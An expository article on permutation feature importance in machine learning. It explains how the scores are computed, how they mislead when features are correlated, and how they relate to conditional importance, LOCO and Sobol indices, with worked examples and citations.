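# Permutation feature importance and stability analysis: how to compute them, when they mislead, and what to use instead

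## What permutation importance measures and where it comes from

Permutation feature importance measures how much a trained prediction model depends on each of its inputs. An analyst shuffles the values in one input column of a data table, runs the unchanged model on the altered table and records how much worse the predictions become. The more the error rises, the more the model's accuracy depended on that column. To analyze stability, the analyst repeats the procedure with other data, another random seed or another model and checks whether the scores and their order stay similar.

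*Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) gives an early example. Breiman trained a model to tell Republicans from Democrats in the US Congress, using 435 members' yes-or-no votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the votes on the fourth issue tripled the model's error rate, and no other issue stood out in the same way. A new model trained on that vote alone misclassified 4.3% of the members in the test data, about the same as a model trained on all 16 votes.

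### Features, models and losses

A model's inputs are its features, and what it predicts is the target. In the Congress example, the features are the 16 votes and the target is the party. Each member is one row of the table.

A linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the features. The analyst chooses that form in advance and training only sets the weights, so the model is easy to interpret by inspecting them. In a non-parametric model, the data determine the form as well. Such models often predict well, but they have no short list of coefficients to inspect. Permutation importance still works for them because it needs only the model's predictions and the true answers.

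The most important non-parametric model for this subject is the random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts rows by a sequence of simple questions ("did this member vote yes on issue 4?") until it reaches a prediction. A small change in the data can produce quite a different tree, so a forest grows hundreds of trees and combines their predictions by majority vote, or by averaging when the target is a number. To keep the trees different from one another, the algorithm trains each tree on its own random draw of rows and, at each branching, chooses the question from only a small random group of features.

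Because the rows for each tree are drawn with replacement, some are drawn more than once and about a third are never drawn. The rows left out are called the tree's out-of-bag rows. Since the tree was not trained on them, they can serve as a small test set without holding out more data.

A loss measures how wrong a prediction is. For a numerical target it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the truth, and for a yes-or-no target it can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The average loss is most informative on held-out data, meaning rows not used in training, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training rows and appear more accurate on them than it would be on new data. In a random forest, each tree's out-of-bag rows can serve as held-out data because that tree was not trained on them.

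### Dependence between features

Features usually carry information about one another. For example, taller people tend to be heavier. A feature's marginal distribution is the distribution of its values over all rows. Its conditional distribution is the distribution of its values among rows where the other features take given values. If the two are the same whatever values the other features take, the feature is independent of the rest.

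Shuffling a feature leaves its marginal distribution unchanged. The vote column still holds the same number of yeses and noes, but they are reassigned among the people. Analysts shuffle the column rather than, for example, fill it with zeros, so that each value remains ordinary for that feature but carries no information about its row. Shuffling also breaks the feature's relationships with the other features, which causes most of the method's problems.

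A feature's association with the target can also be marginal or conditional. It is marginal if the feature is informative alone, and conditional if the feature adds information that the others don't supply. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) illustrates the difference with hospitals. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also have higher death rates, because hospitals that treat many severe cases have more of both. The complication rate therefore predicts deaths when used alone, but the link disappears among patients of similar severity, so a model that already contains severity gains little or nothing from it. Whether the complication rate is "important" depends on which association the analyst means. Strobl and colleagues argue that most applications call for the conditional one, while the original random forest measure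 behaves more like a marginal one.

### Shuffling to score a model and shuffling to test a hypothesis

Permutation importance is easy to confuse with the permutation test, a much older procedure that also works by shuffling data. The theory of permutation tests goes back to Ronald Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman in the 1930s.

An analyst doesn't need a prediction model to test whether the fourth vote is associated with party. The analyst first computes a statistic, such as the gap between the shares of Republicans and Democrats who voted yes. The analyst then shuffles the party labels across the 435 members, computes the gap again, and repeats this a thousand times. If there were no association, the shuffled tables would be just as likely as the real one, so the thousand gaps show how large a gap chance alone produces. A real gap far outside that range is evidence of an association, and the analyst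 usually reports the strength of that evidence as a p-value.

Permutation importance measures how much a fixed model's loss changes when a feature is shuffled. Analysts may shuffle the feature fifty times and average the results to get a steadier score. In a permutation test, they instead compare the real statistic with the spread of the shuffled results. A high importance score therefore can't be read as a small p-value. With enough data, a test can detect an association that barely affects any prediction, and with few rows, a worthless feature can get a fairly high importance score by luck. The importance score can also be used as the statistic in a permutation test.

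In another variant, the analyst shuffles a feature and then retrains the model. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) distinguish this from the fixed-model version, which they call "permute-and-predict". A retrained model can learn that the shuffled column is noise and rely more on other features, whereas a fixed model still uses the shuffled values as if they were real. From here on, "permutation importance" always means the fixed-model version.

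### One score for the whole model

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) divides methods for explaining models into local and global ones. A local method explains a single prediction, such as why the model classified a person as a Democrat, or which change in an application would have turned a refused loan into an approved one. A global method describes how the model behaves on average over a dataset. Permutation importance is global. It gives each feature one score for the whole dataset, which doesn't show how much the feature mattered for any individual row. A feature that alone determines the prediction for one patient in a hundred and has no effect on the other ninety-nine will get a low score.

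The score also differs from sensitivity, which is how steeply the output changes when a feature changes slightly. A model can react sharply to small changes in a feature that contributes little to its overall accuracy. The score has no direction either, so it shows that the fourth vote matters for telling the parties apart, but not which party voted yes.

### From random forests to any model

In the late 1990s, researchers working with neural networks were already adding noise to inputs to see how the error changed. Breiman's version of this idea, which was part of the random forest, is the one that caught on. After growing each tree, the program shuffled one feature at a time among that tree's out-of-bag rows and ran those rows through the tree again. It then collected the votes and reported the percentage rise in the misclassification rate. One run of the forest gave a score for every feature,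 with no separate test set.

Breiman called this approach to importance "only a beginning" and already saw that features with overlapping information make the scores hard to interpret. In diabetes data with eight features, features 2, 8 and 6 had the highest scores, in that order. A forest using only feature 2 had a test error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all eight. Adding feature 8 to feature 2 lowered the error only to 29.4%, because feature 8 repeated some of the same information, while adding feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman also gave the extreme case of two identical features. The forest uses each about equally often, and shuffling either one raises the error by the same amount, but adding one to the other doesn't improve prediction.

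The measure spread quickly, especially in genetics, where researchers had thousands of candidate genes and few patients. The first prominent warning concerned the type of feature rather than correlation. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) simulated datasets of 120 rows with one continuous feature and four categorical ones, which had between 2 and 20 categories. When no feature carried any information, the permutation scores averaged about zero, as they should. But they varied much more for the features with many categories, so such a feature could look important by chance in any single dataset. Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category feature informative, so that the chance of a positive target was 40% in one category and 60% in the other. The standard forest software gave this feature the top unscaled score in only 41%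 of 1,000 simulated datasets. A forest with a fairer rule for choosing splits, trained on rows drawn without replacement, did so in 73%.

Correlation between features became the main concern in 2008, when Strobl and colleagues traced the inflated scores of correlated features to both the way trees choose their splits and the shuffle itself. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues then ran a large simulation study, *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* (2010), which, according to Hooker and Mentch's summary, again found that the importance of correlated features was overestimated.

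Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, defined the measure for any fixed prediction model, not only random forests, and gave it a statistical theory. They express it as a ratio, where 2 means that permuting the feature doubles the loss and 1 means that the loss doesn't change. They prefer the name "model reliance" because "importance" suggests a fact about the world, while the measure describes what one particular model does. Hooker and Mentch, by contrast, argue that analysts should give up permute-and-predict methods when features depend on one another, because these methods force the model to extrapolate.

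The practice has continued despite that advice, and two papers from 2026 show how ordinary the measure has become. In *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants*, Robinson, Harichurn and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to recognise properties of three-dimensional spaces from long series of whole numbers. To find out what the networks had learned, they trained a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs from ten quantities that mathematicians understand, then scored those quantities with permutation importance and two other methods. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (Pagliaro and La Barbera, 2026) reports permutation scores for the image measurements that help a random forest separate gamma rays from the far more numerous cosmic rays.

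Both works caution readers about correlated features when presenting the method. Robinson and colleagues warn that the scores can be too low, because the model may find the same information in an unshuffled feature. For example, the model may split its reliance between two near-copies of a useful feature, so that each scores lower than one would alone. Scores can also be too high, as in the earlier finding, because a useless feature can get credit for a useful one it is correlated with.

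### Why stability became part of the question

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. It determines which shuffle the program draws and, for many models, how training turns out, but it is unrelated to the subject of the data. If vote 4 ranks first in the Congress data under one seed and vote 12 ranks first under the next, the difference cannot reflect anything about the parties, and an explanation based on either ranking would reflect the choice of seed. In 2007, Strobl and colleagues advised repeating the analysis with several seeds before interpreting the scores.

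This was not standard for a long time. Molnar and colleagues noted in 2020 that many explanation methods, including permutation importance, report scores without any measure of uncertainty, even though both the model and the scores depend on a finite sample and would differ with another. More recent work often includes some check. For example, Robinson and colleagues repeated training and scoring with five fixed seeds and checked whether the same quantities were important every time.

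Reseeding one model doesn't show how much importance scores depend on the choice of model. That choice can matter more than the seed, as preliminary results from Pagliaro and La Barbera suggest. Using simulated data from several telescopes, they measured importance by removing a feature, retraining the model, and recording the drop in a quality factor that rewards keeping gamma rays and rejecting background. For a random forest, removing the image width caused the largest drop, 1.44 from a baseline of 5.79. For LightGBM, another tree-based method, with a baseline of 6.73, removing the width lowered the quality factor by only 0.13, and removing a distance measurement caused the largest drop, 1.02.

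A stable ranking can also be wrong. Hooker and Mentch count stability among the attractions of permute-and-predict methods, since the scores are averages over many rows, but they object that these methods are misleading when features are correlated. Repeating the analysis then mostly reproduces the same error, so a stability check can expose a ranking that rests on chance but cannot show that a stable one is right.

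## Deciding what the importance score should describe

A ranking can also be stable but describe the wrong kind of importance, as Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) point out in *Null importance*. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) give an example in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*. They trained a random forest to predict daily bike rentals from 731 days of weather and calendar data, then scored the features with permutation importance and with leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), which measures how much the loss rises when the model is retrained without a feature. Both calculations were correct, but the rankings disagreed because the two methods measure different things.

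Before computing an importance score, an analyst has to decide whether it should describe one model, a training procedure, or the real-world relation between the features and the target. The analyst also has to decide which kind of association between them matters.

### One model, a training procedure or the relation in the world

*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software package for importance scores, distinguishes three things a score can describe. Model importance describes how one trained model uses its features. Learner importance describes a training procedure, or learner, and the models it produces from samples of a given size. Population importance describes the true relation between features and target, through the best possible prediction from those features.

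Model importance is the right target for an audit. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and a regulator wants to know how much the model's accuracy depends on applicants' postcodes. Other models the bank might have trained are irrelevant to this question, and so is the true link between postcode and repayment.

The importance score covers only the model's accuracy. For example, a model might predict a lower chance of repayment for everyone born in March, even though birth month has nothing to do with repayment or with any other feature. If the birth months are shuffled, the model lowers its predictions for a random set of people instead. The average loss stays the same, so the importance score is zero, although the model treats applicants differently by birth month. An auditor who cares about equal approval rates across groups therefore needs a different check. Raskutti and colleagues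 describe that criterion, known as demographic parity, as statistical independence between the predictions and the protected attribute. A model can violate it without using the attribute as an input, if other features carry the same information.

Learner importance suits a comparison of training procedures, such as the one between a random forest and LightGBM on the telescope data. The analyst usually trains each procedure many times on resampled data, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. The scores then show what a procedure uses, which can differ sharply from what the data contain. Raskutti and colleagues give a small example in which the first feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the second feature and the target both equal its square. The second feature carries no information beyond the first. But a linear regression can't compute the square from the first column,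 so without the second column it can do no better than predict the average, and its loss rises from zero to the target's whole variance. A more flexible learner with enough data could learn the square from the first column, so its loss would barely rise.

Researchers doing scientific inference need population importance, because they want to learn about a virus or a hospital rather than a piece of software. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) defines it as the gap between the best achievable predictions with and without a feature, and applies it to the proteins of HIV-1. In *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, Zhao and Williamson (2026) studied which features of the viral envelope help predict whether the antibody VRC01 can neutralise the virus. Using 611 viruses and about 800 sequence features sorted into 14 biological groups,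 they estimated both population importance and importance for the fitted models. Both estimates ranked the sites where the antibody binds to the virus, the sites where the virus binds to the CD4 receptor on human cells, and the exposed surface sites among the highest groups. The two estimates differed more for single features within the antibody's binding sites.

Their simulation shows how much the targets can differ. They generated a yes-or-no outcome that depended on two of 60 independent features. In the population, losing one of those two raised the best achievable squared error by 0.071. The increase was also 0.071 for a fitted logistic regression, which had the right form for these data, but only 0.057 for a linear model. With ensembles built from random forests on 1,000 rows, the average estimate ranged from 0.054 for the strongest configuration to 0.036 for the weakest. In this simulation,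 models that captured the relation poorly made the feature look less important than it was.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) splits the total error in the same spirit:

$$\psi - \hat\phi = (\psi - \phi) + (\phi - \hat\phi)$$

Here $\psi$ is the population importance, $\phi$ is the importance we would measure for the fitted model with unlimited test data, and $\hat\phi$ is the estimate from the available test rows. The gap $\psi - \phi$ is the model error, and $\phi - \hat\phi$ is the estimation error. Extra test rows and shuffles reduce only the estimation error, so a precise score can still be far from the population importance.

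Researchers disagree about how far an importance score should describe the model itself. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, argue that a model only stands in for the process that generated the data. They want analysts to define a population quantity first and treat the model's flaws as an estimation problem. That makes sense for science, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit, which is partly to find those flaws. Ewald and colleagues also warn that many conclusions about the population hold only for a model with the lowest possible loss, and nobody can be certain of having one. Trying to get one also pushes analysts towards the most complex models available, and Ewald and colleagues consider the effects of this on importance scores poorly understood.

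### Marginal and conditional association

Let $Y$ be the target, $X_j$ the feature under study and $X_{-j}$ all the other features. The hospital example showed the difference between marginal association, where $X_j$ alone is informative about $Y$, and conditional association, where $X_j$ adds information about $Y$ that $X_{-j}$ doesn't provide. Either kind can involve any part of the distribution of $Y$, not only its mean. An analyst can also condition on only some of the other features, denoted $X_G$.

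A feature can have a conditional association with the target without a marginal one. For example, the features might be two fair coin flips, with a target that is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads and 0 otherwise (exclusive-or). However the first coin lands, the second is equally likely to match it or differ, so the target is 1 half the time. The first coin alone therefore carries no information about the target, but once the second coin is known, the first determines the target exactly.

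For a less artificial case, suppose that a thermometer's reading rises with the temperature of the room as well as with the patient's fever. Room temperature has no association with fever, but a model can use it to correct the reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the permutation importance of a suppressor in a two-feature problem and finds that it is above zero whenever the two features share noise.

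A noisy copy shows the opposite pattern. Let $X_1$ be a standard normal variable, let the target equal $X_1$, and let $X_2$ be $X_1$ plus independent noise with variance 0.1. Alone, $X_2$ accounts for about 91% of the target's variance, but it adds nothing if we already know $X_1$.

Ewald and colleagues illustrate the choice with a doctor who wants to predict a disease from several biomarkers. To learn which biomarkers go along with the disease, the doctor needs their marginal associations. To decide whether the laboratory could stop measuring one of them without losing accuracy, the doctor needs its conditional association given all the others. A clinic that can afford only a few routine tests needs the biomarker's conditional association given those tests to know whether they can replace it. These answers can differ. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were biomarkers, $X_2$ would be well worth measuring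 in a clinic that can't measure $X_1$, but it would add nothing once $X_1$ was measured.

According to Ewald and colleagues, no single score can track more than one of these relations. They add that a prediction model may be unnecessary for the marginal question, since an analyst can test the association between two columns directly.

### The total Sobol index

For conditional questions, many statisticians take the total Sobol index as the quantity to estimate. It is the increase in the best achievable loss when a feature becomes unavailable:

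$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, m_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(Y, m(X))]$$

In this formula $\ell$ is the loss, $m$ is the best predictor from all the features, $m_{-j}$ is the best predictor without $X_j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the population. With squared error, the best predictor is the mean of $Y$ given the features, and the index becomes

$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}[(m(X) - m_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2],$$

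which is the part of the target's variance that only $X_j$ can explain.

Knowing both of the two coins allows a perfect prediction. With one coin missing, the best prediction is always ½, which gives a squared error of ¼. Each coin therefore has an index of ¼, which is the target's entire variance. The two indices add up to twice that variance, so they can't be read as shares of it.

*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2026) describes the index as a standard importance measure and cites earlier work describing it as the best quantity for finding the features that matter. The index is a property of the population, not of an algorithm, and is easy to interpret in units of loss. If the features affect only the target's mean and the remaining noise is independent of them, the index is zero exactly when a feature adds no predictive information beyond the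 others. The features with positive scores then form the smallest set that keeps all the predictive information, provided that no feature is an exact function of the others.

LOCO estimates the same index directly. Conditional importance is the rise in a fixed model's loss when the analyst redraws a feature from its distribution given the other features. For the best predictor under squared error, it equals twice the index. Permutation importance does not generally converge to the index, but when the features are independent of one another, shuffling a feature is equivalent to redrawing it conditionally.

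The main complaint against the index is how it scores correlated features. In the noisy-copy example, $X_2$ has an index of zero, as it should. But $X_1$, which completely determines the target, gets only 0.09 out of a variance of 1, because $X_2$ could replace most of it. In a linear model, the index is the squared coefficient of $X_j$ times the variance that remains in $X_j$ given the other features. It therefore shrinks as the other features predict $X_j$ better, even if the coefficient stays the same.

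Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2025) reply that whether this is a distortion depends on the purpose. A house's floor area and number of rooms overlap as predictors of its price. Discounting both makes sense to someone looking for unique information, but not to someone looking for any useful predictor. Likewise, a low index gives the doctor good reason to drop a test but little reason to call a biomarker unrelated to the disease.

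### What a zero or non-zero score licenses

Ewald and colleagues worked out which associations an analyst may infer from a score and under what assumptions. The table lists their results for exact scores, which would take unlimited test data to compute. Scores estimated from a finite sample also contain chance error. Cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model is optimal if no other model has a lower average loss.

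| Measure | Score | What an analyst may infer | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Not zero | The feature has a marginal association with the target | Among rows with the same target value, the feature is independent of the other features |
| Permutation importance | Zero | The feature has no marginal association | The model is optimal for cross-entropy, and the feature is independent of the others both overall and among rows with the same target value |
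| Conditional importance | Not zero | The feature has a conditional association given all the others | None about the model, but the redrawn values must follow the true conditional distribution |
| Conditional importance | Zero | The feature has no conditional association | The model is optimal for cross-entropy |
| LOCO | Not zero | The feature has a conditional association given all the others | The models with and without the feature are both optimal, for squared error or cross-entropy |
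| LOCO | Zero | The feature has no conditional association | Both models are optimal for cross-entropy |

A non-zero conditional importance shows that a feature adds information about the target beyond the other features, whatever the model. If the feature adds nothing, its redrawn values relate to the other features and to the target just as the real values do, so using them cannot reduce any model's accuracy on average. This reasoning does not extend to LOCO, since the linear regression that needed a ready-made column of squares had a positive LOCO score for a feature with no conditional association with the target.

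Permutation importance needs the strongest assumptions because shuffling a feature breaks its links with other features, and this alone can raise the loss. For example, if a model contains two useless features that normally cancel each other out, shuffling one of them can increase the loss. Independence between the features is not enough to prevent such an increase. The two coins are independent overall, but they always show opposite faces when the target is 1, so the assumption in the table fails. Shuffling the first coin raises a perfect model's error rate from zero to 50%, although that coin has no marginal association with the target.

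Reyero Lobo and colleagues object to linking permutation importance with marginal association. They consider the best possible predictor rather than the model an analyst has trained. That predictor does not use a feature that adds nothing to the others, so shuffling such a feature changes no prediction. Shuffling a feature it does use must raise the loss. Permutation importance is therefore zero exactly when there is no conditional association. Both earlier examples fit this argument, since the noisy copy would score zero despite its marginal association, and each coin scores above zero despite having no marginal association.

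The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Ewald and colleagues allow for imperfect models and duplicate features, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule out exact duplicates and define the score for the ideal predictor. Models trained on strongly correlated features can fall well short of that ideal, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that its authors know of no fully valid test based on permutation importance. A positive permutation score from a trained model therefore does not establish either kind of association without further assumptions.

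### Why a zero score proves little

The zero rows of the table require cross-entropy because squared error is minimized by predicting the target's conditional mean, regardless of the rest of its distribution. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that affects only the target's variance. In a version of their example, $Y$ is normally distributed around $X_2$ with a standard deviation of $X_1$, where $X_1$ is independent of $X_2$ and equals 1 or 10 with equal probability. The best prediction under squared error is always $X_2$, so an optimal model ignores $X_1$, and the permutation importance, conditional importance and LOCO score of $X_1$ are all zero. But $X_1$ matters a great deal to anyone planning for bad cases, because $Y$ lands more than 3 units from $X_2$ about 0.3% of the time when $X_1$ is 1 and 76% of the time when it is 10.

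The problem mostly disappears for a yes-or-no target if the model predicts probabilities, because the mean is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution. Counting wrong classifications is much cruder, because a feature that moves the chance of a yes between 60% and 90% never changes the best guess and so scores zero.

A feature can also score zero because the model failed to learn its effect. Raskutti and colleagues simulated data with 18 features, six of which carried signal, but only in pairs, much like the two coins. LOCO could in principle have detected all six, but with 500 rows it failed because the boosted trees it relied on did not learn the interactions well enough.

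### Why importance does not show the effect of a change

A doctor who finds an important biomarker may want to treat the disease by changing that biomarker, but can't tell from any of these scores whether that would work. Shuffling a column changes the model's inputs, not the patients. The scores depend only on the model and on how the features and target vary together, and different causal relationships can produce the same pattern. For example, the data could look the same whether a symptom causes a disease or the disease causes the symptom, and the scores would then be the same too.

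Raskutti and colleagues call a feature causally irrelevant if the target's distribution stays the same whatever value someone sets the feature to. Importance scores can be high for causally irrelevant features and low for relevant ones. In one of their simulated designs, hidden variables drive both the features and the target. Each of the affected features improves prediction even when all the others are known, but changing any of them would not change the target.

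A true cause can also score zero. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and the model already uses blood pressure as a feature. Knowing whether a patient took the drug then adds nothing to the prediction, so the drug's conditional importance is zero, even though withholding it would cause more strokes.

If an experimenter assigns a feature's values at random, then under standard conditions the feature is marginally associated with the target exactly when it has a causal effect on the target's overall distribution, as Raskutti and colleagues prove. This causal conclusion depends on the random assignment rather than the importance method, and it covers only the overall distribution. For example, if an experimenter set the first of the two coins at random, the target would be 1 half the time whether that coin showed heads or tails, even though turning it over would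 reverse the target on every toss.

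## Computing permutation importance step by step

Permutation importance describes one trained model, so the analyst computes it after training. The inputs are the model, a table of rows with their true targets, and a loss. The steps are as follows.

1. Run the model on the unaltered rows and average the loss. This average is the baseline.
2. Shuffle the column of one feature, leaving the target and all other columns as they are.
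3. Run the same model on the altered table and average the loss again.
4. Subtract the baseline from the new average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles of the same column and average the differences. The result is the feature's score.
6. Put the original column back and move on to the next feature.

In symbols, let $f$ be the trained model, $\ell$ the loss, $n$ the number of rows and $R$ the number of shuffles. Row $i$ has the features $x_i$ and the target $y_i$, and $x_i^{(r,j)}$ is the same row with the value that shuffle $r$ gave it for feature $j$. The score is the mean loss after shuffling minus the mean loss before:

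$$\widehat{\text{PFI}}_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i^{(r,j)})\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

For example, suppose a model predicts $2x$ on four rows where $x$ is 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the targets are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the baseline loss is zero. If a shuffle puts the column in the order 3, 1, 4, 2, the predictions become 6, 2, 8 and 4, which miss by 4, 2, 2 and 4. The score for this shuffle is the mean squared error, which is 10. The order 2, 1, 4, 3 would give 4, and the order 4, 3, 2, 1 would give 20. The average over all 24 possible orders is 10.

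The method takes little compute because it never retrains the model. It needs $n$ predictions for the baseline and another $nR$ for each feature. With 1,000 rows, 20 features and 10 shuffles per feature, the total is 201,000 predictions.

### What the score equals in a linear model

For a linear model with squared error, a short calculation gives the expected score. Let $\beta_j$ be the model's coefficient for feature $j$, and let $e$ be the model's error on a row before shuffling. Replacing the feature's value $x_j$ with a value $x_j'$ from another row changes the error to $e + \beta_j(x_j - x_j')$. The squared error therefore rises by

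$$\beta_j^2\,(x_j - x_j')^2 + 2\beta_j\, e\,(x_j - x_j').$$

The squared difference between two independent draws from a distribution averages twice its variance, so the first term averages $2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$. The second term averages $2\beta_j$ times the covariance between the error and the feature, which is zero if the errors have no remaining linear relation to the feature. Least squares, the usual way to train a linear regression, makes this covariance exactly zero on the training rows. That leaves

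$$\mathbb{E}[\text{PFI}_j] = 2\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j).$$

Hooker and Mentch prove this result for least-squares regressions, summing the losses over rows instead of averaging them. In the four-row example, the coefficient is 2 and the variance of $x$ is 1.25, so the formula gives 2 × 2² × 1.25 = 10, as before. The formula does not depend on correlations between the features.

The factor of two arises because shuffling removes each row's value and also puts another row's value in its place. Replacing every value with the column's average would raise the loss by only $\beta_j^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$.

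Because the formula squares the coefficient, a feature with twice the coefficient of another gets four times the score if both have the same variance. That variance is measured in the rows used for scoring. For example, a model for patients of all ages may depend heavily on age, but age would score low on a test set of people between 60 and 65. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) extends the formula to additive models, where the prediction is a sum of curves, one for each feature. The score is then twice the variance of the feature's curve.

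On new rows, the errors may still be related to the feature because the model may have learned the wrong coefficient. Suppose the features are independent, the true coefficient is $\beta$, and the model learned $b$. The errors then contain $(\beta - b)x_j$, and the two terms add up to $2b\beta\,\text{Var}(X_j)$. A model that learned 90% of the true coefficient therefore gets 90% of the ideal score.

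### A worked example with four features

Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 rows with four normally distributed features and the target

$$y = 2x_1 + x_3 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a variance of 0.04. The features $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.8, while $x_3$ and $x_4$ are independent. Neither $x_2$ nor $x_4$ affects the target. Burk and colleagues trained a random forest on part of the data and scored it on the remaining rows, with ten shuffles per feature.

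They also ran the calculation with XGBoost, which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. This time they measured accuracy with R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. A feature's importance is the drop in R² after shuffling its values. The ideal scores in the table assume that every feature has a variance of 1 and that the model has learned the true equation.

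| Feature | Coefficient in the data | Ideal rise in squared error | Random forest | Ideal drop in R² | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 8 | 6.67 | 1.59 | 1.62 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.152 | 0 | 0.001 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0 | 0.00007 |

The forest ranks the features correctly, but its scores for the two useful ones are too low. Correlation can't explain the low score for $x_3$, which is independent of the other features. A likelier cause is that each tree predicts the same value for all rows in the same final group, the average of their targets. Rows with extreme values of $x_3$ share a group with less extreme ones, which pulls their predictions towards the middle. By the formula for a wrong coefficient, a score of 1.82 is what a linear model would get if it had learned a coefficient of 0.91 instead of 1. Chance also contributes,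 because the variances in a finite test set can easily differ from 1 by a few percent.

The score for $x_1$ falls short by 17%, compared with 9% for $x_3$. The forest probably uses $x_2$ as a partial substitute for $x_1$, since many splits in its trees are limited to a random subset of features that doesn't include $x_1$. That would also explain why $x_2$ scores 0.152 instead of zero. With XGBoost, which considers all features at every split by default, $x_2$ scored almost zero.

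The drop in R² for $x_1$ exceeds 1 because shuffling $x_1$ raises the ideal model's squared error from 0.04 to 8.04, an increase larger than the target's total variance of 5.04. The model still uses the shuffled values as if they were the original ones, so it predicts much worse than a model that always predicts the mean.

### Which rows to use

Scores from training rows can make pure noise look important. The chapter *Feature Importance* demonstrates this with a support vector machine, a flexible type of model, trained on 200 rows with 50 random features. On the training rows, many features appeared important. On new rows, the ratio of shuffled loss to baseline loss was close to 1 for every feature, so shuffling made hardly any difference.

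The linear formulas show how this happens. A regression trained on noise usually gives each feature a nonzero coefficient $b$, because chance patterns rarely cancel out exactly. On the training rows, the expected score is $2b^2\,\text{Var}(X_j)$, which is positive even for a worthless feature. On new rows, it is $2b\beta\,\text{Var}(X_j)$, which is zero because the true coefficient $\beta$ is zero.

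Computing importance on training rows also inflates the scores of useful features. In *PFI*, a chapter of a seminar book from LMU Munich, Dankers simulated a yes-or-no target that depended on four independent features with coefficients of 2, 3, 1 and 4. With a well-tuned boosting model, the ratios ranged from 1 to 2.4 on test rows and from 1.1 to 4 on training rows. When Dankers let the model overfit, the range became much wider on training rows but hardly changed on test rows. The order of the features stayed the same, but all four had real effects, so the simulation could not show whether a noise feature would outrank a useful one.

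Dankers suggests training rows for analysts who want to know which features the model has learned to use, whether or not they help on new data. This is a reasonable thing to check in an audit, and held-out scores can't show it. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained XGBoost on a small dataset with 20 features and a target, all independent of one another. The permutation scores on test rows indicated that every feature was irrelevant, but SHAP, which measures how far each feature moves the predictions, showed that the model used a number of them. Molnar and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind for finding what drives the predictions. It measures this directly, whereas permutation scores on training rows also depend on how well the model has memorized its training targets.

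Scoring on the training rows is less of a problem when the model is simple and there is plenty of data. Fisher and colleagues prove that the same rows can be used for training and scoring if the class of possible models is restricted enough for the number of rows. A regression with five coefficients and 10,000 rows comes close to meeting this condition, while boosted trees with 200 rows do not.

Held-out rows are the better choice for most purposes. If there are too few rows to set some aside, the analyst can use cross-validation, which trains several models, each with a different part of the data left out, and scores each model on the part left out. The averaged scores describe the training procedure instead of one particular model. Random forests don't need cross-validation here because the analyst can use the out-of-bag rows.

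### Which loss, and whether to report a difference or a ratio

The loss should match what counts as a bad prediction in the application, because the choice of loss affects how far apart the scores are. In the four-feature example, the ideal scores for $x_1$ and $x_3$ are 8 and 2 under squared error, but about 2.1 and 1.0 under absolute error. The gap is wider under squared error because it gives large mistakes extra weight, and shuffling $x_1$ causes larger mistakes than shuffling $x_3$.

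Cross-entropy becomes infinite when a model assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Ewald and colleagues show this with a perfect model of the two coins, where the target is 1 if exactly one coin lands heads. After an analyst shuffles one coin, the model still assigns probability 1 to its predictions but is wrong about half the time, so the importance is infinite. Real models seldom assign probabilities of exactly zero, but a few very confident mistakes can still dominate the average loss.

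Some software uses metrics where higher is better, such as R² or negative squared error. The importance is then the baseline minus the value after shuffling, so a positive importance still means the predictions became worse.

Fisher and colleagues divide the shuffled loss by the baseline instead of subtracting. The ratio has no units, which helps when comparing models that predict different things, such as house prices and temperatures. Within one model, both methods rank the features the same way because every feature has the same baseline.

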